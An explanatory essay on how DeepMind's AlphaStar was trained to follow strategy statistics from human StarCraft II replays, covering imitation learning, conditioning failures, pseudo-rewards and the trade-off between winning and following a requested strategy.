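# How AlphaStar's StarCraft II policy was steered by strategy statistics from human games

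## StarCraft II, AlphaStar and what it means to steer a policy by an input

AlphaStar is a program that plays StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game from Blizzard Entertainment. DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, presented it in January 2019. That October, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. During training, AlphaStar received its view of the game and a second input, called z, which summarised the strategy that one human had followed in one match. For the agents that DeepMind most wanted to strengthen, training rewarded play that matched this summary. AlphaStar's ranking does not show how far z controlled its play.

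### The game

In the usual match, two players each command one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own buildings and units. Both begin with a small base and a few workers, which gather minerals and vespene gas. The players spend these on more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the match. There are no turns, so both players give orders continuously, and a typical game lasts about ten minutes. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, distinguishes managing the economy (macro) from controlling individual units (micro), two skills that a player must balance.

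Buildings unlock other buildings and units. A Protoss player who wants aircraft needs a Stargate, which, according to StrategyWiki, requires a Cybernetics Core. Advanced units also require gas, as Nebu notes in *Game Guide*, Blizzard's series for players, so the player must first build a gas extractor and produce the workers to run it. Each player sees only the ground near their own units. The rest is hidden by what players call the fog of war, so they send units to see what the opponent is building, which is called scouting.

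The opening matters so much because economic growth compounds. A worker built in the first minute gathers resources for the rest of the match, and some of those resources go into building more workers. In *StarCraft*, a book on the first game in the series, Simon Dor argues that the first seconds of a competitive match therefore matter more than the last. He describes a tournament game in which the professional Gregory "IdrA" Fields cancelled his second base with a misplaced click, lost 100 minerals and some building time, and resigned immediately. Fields may have given up too soon, but early choices do have effects beyond the opening. In Team Liquid's *On Preparation and Build Orders*, a coach explains that a player who has put nearly everything into the economy stays vulnerable to an opponent who has put nearly everything into an attack, until the first player changes course and prepares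 for it.

A build order is the order in which a player makes their first buildings and units, and no build order is best against all others. In 2014, a player called Vetiton, writing on the Team Liquid forum, sorted openings into aggressive, standard and greedy ones (greedy openings neglect defence to grow the economy). Aggressive beats greedy, greedy beats standard, and standard beats aggressive. In Vetiton's example, which uses made-up numbers, greedy has only a slight edge over standard, and the other two advantages are twice as large. The mix that no opponent can exploit is then 20% aggressive, 40% standard and 40% greedy. Vetiton also checked the approach on 101 replays of Zerg against Zerg and found frequencies fairly close to the model's. Another forum member objected that Vetiton sorted the openings by the timing of a single building, which puts some very aggressive builds among the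 standard ones.

That objection weakens the percentages more than it weakens the cycle. Among DeepMind's own agents playing Protoss against Protoss, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. Nearly all of these trios involved agents trained to look for weaknesses, and agents differ in more than their openings. Still, opponents can prepare for a player with only one opening, whether it is a person or a program.

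### One choice at forty seconds

Two Protoss openings show how early a player commits to a strategy. The cannon rush attacks with Photon Cannons, which are defensive towers. As Nebu describes it, the player sends a worker to the enemy base right after placing the first Pylon (a building that powers others around it), builds a Forge at home to unlock the cannons, and places another Pylon near the enemy. The player then adds cannons, each within range of the last, until they can fire on the enemy's buildings. In the other opening, the player works toward early flying units. The columns below follow builds from Spawning Tool, a site that collects timed build orders. The first is a build that fits the cannon rush, and the second is one for early flying units.

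| Game time | Cannon rush | Early flying units |
|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | Pylon | Pylon |
| 0:41 to 0:43 | Forge | Gateway |
| 0:51 | | Assimilator (extracts gas) |
| 1:11 to 1:34 | three more Pylons | second base |
| 1:40 | | Cybernetics Core |
| 1:49 to 2:08 | five Photon Cannons | workers, a Pylon, one ground unit |
| 2:24 | | Stargate |
| 2:59 | | Phoenix, the first aircraft |

The two players do almost the same thing until about 0:40. By 2:08 the rusher has five cannons, no gas and no Gateway, and has added no workers since 1:00. If the rusher now switched to aircraft and kept the other build's pace of 2 minutes 18 seconds from Gateway to Phoenix, the first Phoenix would come at about 4:26 instead of 2:59, with a smaller economy behind it. The other player has no Forge and so cannot place cannons. Nebu calls the rush an "all-in", meaning it stakes the match on one attack, and says the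 answer is scouting. According to DeepMind, agents favoured such rushes early in the first AlphaStar's training and dropped them later.

### AlphaStar in brief

At each step AlphaStar receives a list of the units it can see and chooses what to do, with which units, where, and when to look again. There are about 10^26 possible choices per step. A neural network called the policy makes the choice. Vinyals and colleagues write it as π(a | s, z), the probability of each action a given everything the agent has observed and done so far (s) and the requested strategy (z). The network has a memory that it carries from step to step, so a building that a scout saw in minute two can still affect a choice in minute six.

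Training had two stages. In the first, the policy learned from recorded human games to predict the player's next action. The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. If human players choose Gateway or Forge half the time each, and a policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence of the policy from the humans is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. This stage produced the supervised policy.

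In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the agents played one another, and training adjusted them to increase their reward. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the match. Because thousands of actions come before the reward, the agent also trained a value function, which estimates the final reward from the current position. When an action turned out better than the estimate, training made it more probable. A KL penalty kept the agent close to the supervised policy. The opponents came from a league, a growing collection of current agents and frozen older copies.

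DeepMind compared agents by Elo, a rating system that estimates a player's chance of winning from the difference in points. Vinyals and colleagues give that chance as 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)) for a lead of d points, which is 73% for a lead of 400. They also give an approximation based on the normal curve, which yields 84% for the same lead. Elo gaps in their results are therefore a reliable guide to how agents rank but only a rough guide to win rates. Blizzard's public server uses a similar rating, MMR, in which a lead of 568 points means about an 84% chance of winning.

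### The problem that z was meant to solve

The statistic z lists the first 20 buildings and units that a human player made in one match, along with the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during that match. DeepMind used it because random exploration almost never finds a long, coherent new strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it occasionally builds an aircraft by chance, it will use it badly and lose more often, so training makes aircraft less probable, and the policy never learns to use them well enough to make them worth building. To get past this point by luck, the agent would have to construct the right buildings in the right order and then use the new units well, over thousands of steps. Even if only 20 of those steps mattered, and the agent had a one in ten chance of getting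 each right (numbers invented here for scale), the whole sequence would occur about once in 10^20 games.

In experiments, agents that relied on chance to explore did badly. When Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) opened StarCraft II to researchers, their reinforcement-learning agents made no significant progress on full matches, though weaker networks and less computing power could explain that result. The 2019 comparison is cleaner because it removed only the human data. On one map, Protoss against Protoss, the agent trained without human data reached 149 Elo, on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent has 418. The agent that used human data in every way DeepMind had devised reached 1,540. This is evidence that human data as a whole helped, and z was one part of it.

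An agent can struggle to find a strategy, and it can also lose one it has. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that accompanied the October paper, describes how this happens. Plain reinforcement learning works on the strategies that are easier to improve, so the neglected ones look worse and worse until the agent abandons them. Giving the agent strategy statistics from human games as an input counteracts this, at least in principle, because they keep prompting it to play the neglected openings.

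### Three things to ask of a steering input

Adherence is how closely the agent's behaviour matches what its input specifies. To measure it, researchers give the agent a z, let it play, summarise the game in the same form as z and compare the two.

Responsiveness is how much the policy's behaviour changes when the input changes but the game state does not. In the notation above, it is the difference between π(a | s, z) and π(a | s, z′), where z and z′ are different requests. The policy draws its actions at random from its probabilities, so two games under the same request will also differ. A test over whole games therefore needs many games for each request, and the difference between requests has to exceed the variation among games under the same request.

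An agent can have high adherence and no responsiveness. Imagine 100 human replays, of which 90 open with aircraft and 10 with a cannon rush, and an agent that has learned to open with aircraft in every game and ignore z. Given the z from each replay in turn, the agent plays the requested opening 90 times. Its adherence is 90%, which looks like good control, but its responsiveness is zero, because it still builds its Gateway at 0:41 when an aircraft request is replaced with a cannon rush or removed. The 90% reflects the mix of requests, and would have been 10% if 90 of the replays had been cannon rushes. An agent could also be highly responsive with zero adherence, if it opened with cannons whenever the request was for aircraft and with aircraft whenever it was for cannons.

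The timing of the test also matters. At 0:40 both Protoss openings are still available, and changing z could send the agent either way. At 2:08, with a Forge at home and five cannons beside the enemy base, almost any competent policy will continue the rush whatever z contains. An agent may therefore look unresponsive late in a match because it has few reasonable options left. For the same reason, a late action that fits the request is weak evidence that the request caused it.

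The input may also make the agent win more, in two ways. A good request may help during the match itself, or the requests may improve the agent during training by making it practise strategies it would otherwise have dropped. Only the second could have helped AlphaStar against human players online, because DeepMind requested no particular opening in those games. A gain in strength therefore doesn't show that the input controls the agent. Control can even reduce strength, since an agent that follows a request for a cannon rush will go ahead with it against an opponent who has seen it coming. Training on wins alone would push a policy to disregard such requests, so DeepMind added a separate reward for following z. Vinyals and colleagues report many measurements of strength, but their main text and methods give no figure for how often a trained agent followed z.

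## Learning from human replays to play a requested strategy

Before AlphaStar played for a reward, DeepMind trained one policy for each race to predict what human players did next. Most of the time, the policy also received z, a summary of what the player went on to build. Any ability AlphaStar had to play a requested strategy began in this imitation stage.

### From replay to training example

A replay is a recording from which StarCraft II can reconstruct a whole match. Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 replays from a public, anonymised collection. The players were rated above 3,500 MMR, which put them in the top 22%, and they played on versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6. Each replay yields a long series of examples that pair what the player could see at a given moment with what the player then did.

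DeepMind extracted a z for each player from the same replay. Part of z is the build order, which lists the player's first 20 buildings and units in sequence, without clock times. The rest is the cumulative statistics, which record what was present during the match but not how much of it there was. If one player makes a single Void Ray (a Protoss aircraft) and another makes fifteen, their cumulative statistics have the same entry for it. An agent can therefore match z perfectly and still play a match quite different from the original.

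Although z covers the whole match, the policy receives it from the start. When the policy learns to imitate a player's first Pylon at 0:20, its input already includes the aircraft the player produced at minute nine.

David Choi, one of the DeepMind researchers who designed the network, writes in his 2020 master's thesis that z could be treated as part of the first observation, but he keeps it separate for clarity. At every step the policy receives z along with its previous action, the current observation and its memory of the match so far, so it does not have to remember the requested strategy. It then chooses an action in parts, starting with the action's type (building a Stargate, for example), and each choice depends on the earlier ones. Most of the information in z is about action types.

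For each piece of an action, DeepMind measured the KL divergence between the human's choice and the policy's probabilities. Because the human made a single choice, the divergence reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gave that choice. The divergence is 0.11 when p is 90% and 2.30 when p is 10%. Over many games, the average divergence is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the human frequencies.

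In 10% of cases, DeepMind set z to zero. No real match has an empty build order, so the network should easily distinguish this input from a genuine request. The best prediction when z is zero is the mix of everything human players did in that position, while a real z narrows the mix to what players did in matches that ended up with that summary. One network therefore holds both a conditional and an unconditional policy, and the unconditional policy can serve as the baseline for testing how much the network responds to z. DeepMind also used the unconditional policy on the public server, where the version trained only by imitation rated above 84% of human players.

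### Fine-tuning on strong players' wins

DeepMind then trained the policy further on a much smaller set of about 16,000 games won by players above 6,200 MMR. In Protoss against Protoss, this raised the policy's win rate against Elite, one of the game's built-in scripted opponents, from 87% to 96%. Because DeepMind selected these games for both player skill and winning, the result does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

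The win rate also doesn't measure whether the policy follows the strategy statistics z. The most relevant observation that Vinyals and colleagues report is that the fine-tuned agents can build every unit in the game and that their play varies noticeably from match to match. An agent can't follow a request for a unit it never learned to build, so this breadth is necessary for control, but it is only weak evidence of control. Human players also build every unit, so a policy that ignored z and reproduced the human mix would show the same variety.

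Fine-tuning could also have narrowed the range of strategies the policy could play. Professionals and near-professionals may avoid openings that are common among weaker players, in which case the policy saw few examples of them during fine-tuning. The policy could still build everything, which suggests that the loss was not drastic, but making a unit once is much easier than carrying out the strategy that depends on it.

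### What a request does to the policy's choices

A policy trained to the lowest possible cost reproduces the human frequencies among matches that share its position s and its request z. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, relates these to the frequencies without z:

P(a | s, z) = P(a | s) × P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

P(a | s) is how often human players take action a in position s. P(z | s, a) is how often a match ends with the summary z when they take that action there, and P(z | s) is how often it does so across all the actions they take there.

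As an example with invented numbers, suppose z had only one entry, for whether Void Rays appeared. In a certain position, 30% of players build a Stargate next. Void Rays appear in 90% of those matches, and in 5% of the others because the player builds a Stargate later. They therefore appear in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5% of all matches from this position. Requesting Void Rays raises the probability of building the Stargate next to 0.27 / 0.305, or about 89%. Requesting a match without them lowers it to about 4%, and with no request it stays at 30%.

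The request multiplies the odds of the action by the ratio of the two percentages, here 90 / 5 = 18. An action that is equally common with and without Void Rays has a ratio of 1, so the request doesn't change its odds. This is probably true of most actions, such as sending workers to mine or pulling back a damaged unit. A well-trained policy should therefore respond strongly to z at a few decisions and hardly at all at the rest.

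The result also depends on the starting frequency. If only one player in 1,000 built a Stargate in this position, the same factor of 18 would raise the probability to less than 2%. Conditioning only reweights what people did, so an action that nobody took still has zero probability. But the build order has a much stronger effect than a single entry about Void Rays. When z lists the Stargate as the next building, nearly every human match with that z has a Stargate next, so the factor becomes enormous. By this arithmetic, the policy should follow even an unusual build order closely and treat the cumulative statistics as looser hints.

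Using z lowers the network's training loss. In the Void Ray example, an ideal prediction has an average loss of 0.61 without z and 0.23 with it. But the loss falls only at decisions where z is informative, and a match contains thousands of actions. A network could therefore imitate people well by the overall measure and still make poor use of z at the few moments that decide the strategy.

When the agent plays its own matches, its position can conflict with the requested strategy. During imitation the two always agree, because both come from the same match. But in its own matches the agent samples actions from its probabilities, so it may place a Gateway at 0:41 when the request was for a cannon rush that opens with a Forge. No human match with that exact build order passed through this position, so P(z | s) is zero and Bayes' rule leaves the action probabilities undefined. The network still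 produces probabilities, but imitation doesn't determine whether they lead it, for example, to add the Forge late or to abandon the rush.

### A label taken from a finished match

DeepMind computed z from the finished match, so z reflects the opponent's play and the length of the game as well as the strategy of the player it summarises. This difficulty is deeper than those caused by rare events and slips, because it would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

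Choi's thesis uses Banshees to explain why exploration is hard, but the example also shows how the opponent matters. Banshees are Terran aircraft that can turn invisible and harass an opponent without the right defences. To use them well, a player has to scout the opponent, construct a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloak and then control it skilfully. Players often build Banshees because of what their scout saw, but z records only the Banshees, not the reason for them. In human matches, a z that includes Banshees would therefore tend to occur with poorly defended opponents. If the agent gets the same z against a well-defended opponent, the few human matches that fit both the position and the request are ones in which the player built Banshees anyway. The policy copies those players, so it follows the request well but probably loses more often.

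Conversely, the agent can do what the human players did and still fail to produce the requested match. Carriers are large Protoss aircraft that usually appear late. Suppose that at minute three, half the players build defences and half don't. The opponent attacks early in 40% of matches, and a player without defences then loses immediately. Carriers eventually appear in every match that continues past this point, so players with defences always reach them, while players without defences reach them 60% of the time. (These numbers are again invented, and the real game is much messier.)

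A policy asked for Carriers should always defend, but imitation teaches it to defend only as often as the players who reached Carriers did. Among matches that contain Carriers, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% had defences, so the ideal imitator defends 62.5% of the time and reaches Carriers in 85% of its own matches. In the other 15% it fails to follow the request, and no amount of training on these replays would remove those failures. The players who reached Carriers without defences were lucky in their opponents, but the label makes skipping defences look like a sound way to get Carriers.

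### The theory of lucky labels

Decision Transformer and related methods, developed later, train a policy to imitate recorded play, with the total reward of each recording (its return) as an extra input. After training, the user requests a high return. AlphaStar's imitation stage has the same structure, but with a strategy as the extra input instead of a return.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated the failure with a small gambling game. The recorded player picks one of three actions at random. One always pays 1. Another loses 2.5 on average but pays exactly 1 half the time. Among recordings that paid 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble and got lucky. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. Collecting more recordings does not help, because one third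 is the correct frequency. In the paper's experiment, the return-conditioned policy averaged −0.02 at best, against 1.0 for the safe action.

Their main theorem states when imitation does work. They call a request z consistently achievable if the expected distance between z and the summary of the agent's own match is zero. They prove that an ideal imitator achieves this if and only if z carries no information about how the environment will respond, meaning that, given the history and the actions, knowing z does not change the probabilities of the next state.

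Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, arrive at a closely related condition, and their proof makes the reason easy to see. In the notation used for AlphaStar, with o for what the agent observes next, the probability of a whole recorded match given its label splits into two products:

P(match | z) = ∏ P(aₜ | sₜ, z) × ∏ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, z)

Imitation copies the first product, the player's choices. When the agent plays for itself, the second product comes from the environment, whose responses do not depend directly on z. The agent's matches therefore resemble the labelled human ones only if removing z from the second product changes nothing. In the Carrier example it changes a lot, because no undefended player faced an early attack in the human matches that contain Carriers, while an undefended agent faces one 40% of the time.

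Requests for exceptional results make this worse. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 10, while the other gives 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A policy asked for a reward of 100 chooses the second action, although its average reward is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that requesting a high return favours actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average. In StarCraft II, the equivalent would be a z from a greedy player whom nobody happened to attack. An agent that imitates this player would also neglect its defence, but against ordinary opponents, who may attack.

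Both 2022 papers propose changing the label so that it contains only what the agent controls. Yang and colleagues learn a label from each recording and penalise mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the label and the next reward or state. They prove that, under this constraint, the policy's expected return matches what the label predicts, provided the recordings reflect the real environment and training is error-free. Paster and colleagues group recordings by behaviour, in a way that hides chance events, and replace each return with its group's average. In the gambling game, this puts all the lucky and unlucky gamblers in the same group.

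Their test on the board game Connect Four is the closest to StarCraft II because the uncertainty comes from an opponent. The opponent has a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column, and some of the recordings came from a player who always used that column. Their method reached an average reward of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. Plain return conditioning scored lower, but the size of the gap is uncertain because they report at most 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the results table.

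This remedy does not transfer directly to AlphaStar. Averaging works for the returns of a group of matches, but the average of a cannon rush and an early aircraft opening is not a strategy anyone could play. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only requests for a return and that averages may suit other kinds of goals less well. Yang and colleagues' method is more flexible, but it would replace z with a learned code. A person can read build orders and pick out the one with a cannon rush, as DeepMind did for its validation agents, but could not do this as easily with learned codes.

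### How bad is it?

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues in reply that these failures come from a mismatch between the event that defines success and the objective used to judge the policy. In the example with the payoff of 100, the policy is asked for a rare jackpot but judged on its average payoff. When the success event and the objective match, imitating successes improves on the recorded play, but too cautiously, especially where individual actions have little influence on success.

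For a single decision, let w be the chance of success after each action, and let w̄ be its average over the recorded players. Imitating only the successes multiplies the probability of each action by w / w̄. The new success rate is therefore w̄ + Var(w) / w̄, where Var(w) is the variance of w across the players' choices. This is never lower than w̄, and it is barely higher if all the actions have similar chances of success.

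If a match with Carriers counts as a success, the human rate in the example above is 80% and the variance is 0.04, which gives 0.80 + 0.04 / 0.80 = 85%, as before. So the request makes Carriers more common than in undirected play, but the rate is still well below the 100% that a sensible player could reach.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues describe two slot machines, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10% of the time. The recorded players choose the better machine only 10% of the time, so each machine accounts for half of the recorded wins. A policy that imitates only the winning plays therefore chooses each machine equally often and wins 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this highly suboptimal, since always playing the better machine wins 90% of the time, but it is still a large improvement on the recorded players, who won 18%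 of the time.

The same formula applies to AlphaStar's fine-tuning, which conditioned on victory by selecting winning matches. Suppose that 10% of players use an opening that wins 55% of the time and the rest use one that wins 45%. Among the winners, 12% used the better opening, and a policy that copies them wins 46.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% for one that copies all players. Such small gains might add up over a long match, but judging by this example, much of the rise from 87% to 96% seems to have come from copying stronger players.

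For z, the damage depends on how much the opponent can influence the statistics. A player completes much of the build order before any serious fighting. The cumulative statistics cover the whole match, so they reflect the opponent's influence much more, as well as the length of the game. The supervised policy would therefore probably follow a requested build order more closely than requested cumulative statistics, but DeepMind did not measure this. Vinyals and colleagues say that choosing the statistics required knowledge of StarCraft. Their choice covers openings and units but leaves out the result of the match, which is the most obvious product of luck.

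Repeating the procedure would shrink the remaining gap. In the Carrier example, the agent that defends 62.5% of the time could play new matches, and imitating those that reached Carriers would raise its rate of reaching them from 85% to 89%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies how quickly this kind of method converges. A second round needs matches that the agent played under the request, but AlphaStar's imitation stage used only matches played by people.

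## Rewarding the agent for following the statistic during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning let AlphaStar practice following a requested strategy in its own matches, which the human replays could not do. DeepMind drew a strategy statistic, z, at random from the human data, gave it to a main agent, and compared the agent's match with what z listed. The agent could earn pseudo-rewards, separate from the reward for winning, for staying close to z.

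Other game-playing systems of the period also used rewards besides winning. Vinyals and colleagues mention OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 from handcrafted rewards, and a system for the shooter Quake III Arena whose pseudo-rewards evolved during training. AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards differ in that their target changes with the requested z, so building a Stargate can bring the agent closer to one z and take it further from another.

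### Two distances

For the build order, the pseudo-reward uses the edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one list into another. A change inserts an item, deletes one or replaces one. Suppose z requests the first row below and the agent builds the second. (A Nexus is a Protoss base.)

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Pylon | Gateway | Assimilator | Nexus | Cybernetics Core |
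| Executed | Pylon | Gateway | Gateway | Assimilator | Cybernetics Core |

The edit distance between the requested and executed lists is 2. Inserting a second Gateway after the first and deleting the Nexus turns the requested list into the executed one. A single change would not be enough. Because the lists have the same length, it would have to be a replacement, which would fix only one of the two places where they differ.

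Comparing the lists position by position would also give 2 here, but on longer lists it can greatly overstate the difference. If an agent builds one extra Pylon at the start and then follows a 20-item request perfectly, every requested item moves back one place, and nearly all of them may mismatch. The edit distance is at most 2, with one edit to remove the extra Pylon and one to add the last requested item, which no longer fits among the first 20.

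The edit distance gives every item the same weight, though some matter far more than others. In a cannon rush, replacing the Forge counts as one change, just like replacing a late worker, but without a Forge the agent can't place any cannons. The agent then loses reward for the missing cannons too, so the distance reflects the Forge's importance only indirectly.

The location of buildings also matters, because five Photon Cannons beside the enemy base are a rush, while five at home are a defence. If the distance compares only building types, both get the same reward. The paper's methods section defines the build order by what the player constructed, but it doesn't explain whether the pseudo-reward counts location and refers to a supplementary file for the details.

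For the cumulative statistics, the pseudo-reward uses the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ between two lists of the same length. In this invented example, z comes from a player who used aircraft, but the agent built a Robotics Facility and produced Immortals (armoured ground units).

| Entry | Requested | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 1 | 1 |
| Nexus | 1 | 1 |
| Stargate | 1 | 0 |
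| Void Ray | 1 | 0 |
| Robotics Facility | 0 | 1 |
| Immortal | 0 | 1 |

The distance is 4, although the agent made only one strategic choice differently, because a different production building also means different units. The Nexus entry matches even if the agent never built the second base in z, because every Protoss player starts with a Nexus.

An agent can also reduce this distance just by building one Stargate and one Void Ray late in the game and never using them, which corrects two of the four entries. The pseudo-reward alone can therefore only make the agent build aircraft, and the agent has to learn how to use them from winning and losing.

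### When the agent earns them

Each type of pseudo-reward is active (non-zero) with a probability of 25%. Vinyals and colleagues don't say whether the draws for the two types are independent. If they are, and DeepMind makes them once per match, both types are active in 6.25% of matches, exactly one in 37.5%, and neither in 56.25%, so in most matches the agent gets no direct reward for matching z.

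The independence assumption affects the last figure only moderately. The share of matches with no pseudo-reward would be 75% if the two types were always active together and 50% if they never were. Counting the types differently has a larger effect. If units, buildings, effects and upgrades each had their own draw, there would be five types, and only 24% of matches would have no pseudo-reward.

It is also unclear whether the agent still receives z in a match without pseudo-rewards. According to the main text, the agent either receives z and is rewarded for following it, or trains unconditionally and chooses its own strategy. If this describes individual matches, the agent doesn't receive z when the rewards are off. But it may describe different agents, since the exploiters trained without z. The methods section adds the 25% probability without mentioning any change to the policy's input,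 which suggests that the agent still receives z.

It isn't clear from the methods whether the main agents played any matches without z during reinforcement learning, but there is some indirect evidence that they did. DeepMind entered them on the public server with the unconditional policy, and they reached Grandmaster level. If they had always received a z during training, that policy would have improved only through the weights it shares with the conditional one. That is possible, but training the unconditional policy directly would be the more obvious way to get a strong one.

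How strongly training encourages the agent to follow z depends on when the agent receives it. If z is always present and the policy can't tell when the rewards are off, it must respond to z the same way whether or not matching it earns anything, so each pseudo-reward counts at 25% of its value on average. If z appears only when at least one type of pseudo-reward is active, receiving z is itself a sign that matching it may earn a reward. Each type is then active in 0.25 / 0.4375, or 57%, of the matches in which the agent receives z.

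### How a reward changes the policy

AlphaStar uses separate value functions to predict the result of the match, the reward for matching the build order, and the reward for matching the cumulative statistics. Each takes the strategy statistic z and the state of the match as input.

The value functions need z because the same position has a different value under different requests. An agent with a Forge at home at 0:43 is on course for its build-order reward if the request is a cannon rush, but has already made a mistake if the request is aircraft. A value function without z could only predict the average of the two. Ordinary progress would then come out better than predicted for the cannon-rush agent and worse than predicted for the aircraft agent, although neither had just done anything unusual.

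Training uses the advantage, which is the difference between what followed an action and what the value function predicted. In an invented example, the agent is asked for a cannon rush but builds a Gateway instead of a Forge at 0:41. Because the rush is risky, this raises the predicted match result by 0.10, but it lowers the weighted build-order pseudo-reward by 0.15. If that pseudo-reward is active, the combined advantage is −0.05, and training makes the Gateway less likely. Otherwise, the advantage is +0.10, and training makes it more likely.

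If the policy receives z whether or not the pseudo-reward is active, and no other input distinguishes the two cases, both effects change the same probabilities. With the pseudo-reward active a quarter of the time, their average is 0.25 × (−0.05) + 0.75 × 0.10, or about +0.06. The agent would learn to build the Gateway, even though following z earns more reward whenever the pseudo-reward is active.

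The complete training loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a weighted sum. Written schematically, it is:

loss = Σₖ (policy lossₖ + value lossₖ) + KL penalty − entropy

Here k runs over the match result and each pseudo-reward, and every term has its own weight. The policy losses make actions with a positive advantage more probable. The value losses make the predictions more accurate. The entropy is high when the policy spreads its probabilities over many actions, so subtracting it makes the policy less likely to settle on one action too early.

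The weights determine how much winning the agent would give up to match z. Vinyals and colleagues don't state them in the paper, but refer to supplementary files for the pseudocode and hyper-parameters (settings that the designers choose and the network doesn't learn). DeepMind's public AlphaStar code doesn't provide the weights, because it includes the network architectures and tools for learning from recorded matches but no code for reinforcement learning on new matches.

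In *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the system at a small scale from the paper and the pseudocode. Their loss has the same components, and they place the pseudo-rewards in the part that trains the policy and value functions together. They used smaller values for many of AlphaStar's hyper-parameters and report that the final performance was not ideal, so their version helps confirm the structure of the loss but not how well the pseudo-rewards work.

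Their version passes the output b of the value network through (2/π) arctan(πb/2), which always lies between −1 and 1. This range fits the result of a match, which is −1, 0 or +1. An edit distance over 20 items can reach 20, so a value function of this form could predict the build-order reward only if a small weight scaled that reward down.

### Learning from matches that follow a request and lose

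A requested strategy often fails at first, and an agent that learned only from the final result would treat every action it took in those matches as bad. The upgoing policy update (UPGO), part of AlphaStar's policy loss, reduces this problem. For each action, UPGO uses the actual result of the match if all the agent's later actions turn out at least as well as the value function predicted. Otherwise, it uses the value function's prediction for the position where the agent first took an action that turned out worse.

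Suppose the agent is asked to build aircraft, and the value function predicts results of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 as the agent builds its Stargate and first Void Rays. The agent then sends them into a bad fight, the prediction falls to −0.5, and the agent loses the match. If training used only the final result, every action would get a return of −1. UPGO instead gives the first two actions a return of 0.4, so their advantages are 0.4 and 0.2 and training makes this opening more probable. The action that led to the bad fight gets a return of −0.5 against a prediction of 0.4, so training makes it less probable.

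Vinyals and colleagues tested this part of the method by training a single agent against a fixed set of ten Protoss opponents. The agent's average win rate was 49% with V-trace, an existing method that corrects for learning from matches played by a slightly older version of the policy. Adding TD(λ), which trains the value function on a blend of its own later predictions and the actual rewards, raised the win rate to 73%, and then adding UPGO raised it to 82%. These win rates measure playing strength, so they support the general method but don't show how much it helped the agent follow requested strategies.

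The value functions also received the opponent's observations during training, which made a much larger difference. Without them, the win rate in the same kind of test fell from 82% to 22%. This matters for z because a requested strategy can fail through poor play or because the opponent happens to be well prepared for it, and a good prediction can distinguish the two cases. The policy never received the opponent's observations.

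### When ignoring z pays

Suppose an agent wins 60% of its matches when it plays freely and 50% when it follows z. Without draws, its expected result is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which falls from 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when it follows z. An agent that maximises its total reward will follow z only if doing so raises its weighted pseudo-rewards by at least 0.2.

How large they must be depends on the uncertainties above. The table shows the weighted gain the agent needs from each pseudo-reward, when active, to break even. It assumes two types of pseudo-reward, each independently active with 25% probability. The middle column applies if following z improves only one of them, such as the build order, and the right-hand column if it improves both equally.

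| When the agent receives z | Gain needed from one | Gain needed from each of two |
|---|---|---|
| Only when every relevant pseudo-reward is active | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| When at least one type is active | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| In every match | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If the agent receives z in every match, the same request therefore needs a pseudo-reward four times as large as it would if the reward were always active. The paper does not give the weights, so readers cannot work out from it which requests were worth following.

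The agent can follow part of the request and ignore the rest, because both distances decrease one step at a time. Suppose the agent receives z in every match, and each correct build-order item adds w to the weighted reward when that reward is active. The item then adds 0.25w on average, while lowering the win rate by Δp reduces the expected reward by 2Δp, so the agent should follow the item if Δp is less than w / 8. With w = 0.08, it would build each item that lowers its win rate by less than one percentage point and skip the rest.

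An agent trained this way could match 18 of 20 requested items and still not play the requested strategy, if the two it left out were the risky ones that defined the strategy. Its average distance from the request would still be small, so a test would have to check the defining items separately to detect the problem.

The expected reward an agent gives up by following z also changes during training. An agent that has hardly practised aircraft might win 30% of its matches with them and 60% without, so using them would lower its expected reward by 0.6. After enough practice it might win 55% with them, and the difference would be only 0.1. A pseudo-reward worth 0.3 on average would be too small to offset the loss at the start but more than enough later. The agent must therefore keep using aircraft long enough to improve with them. Starting from the supervised policy helps, because that policy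 can already play aircraft to some extent.

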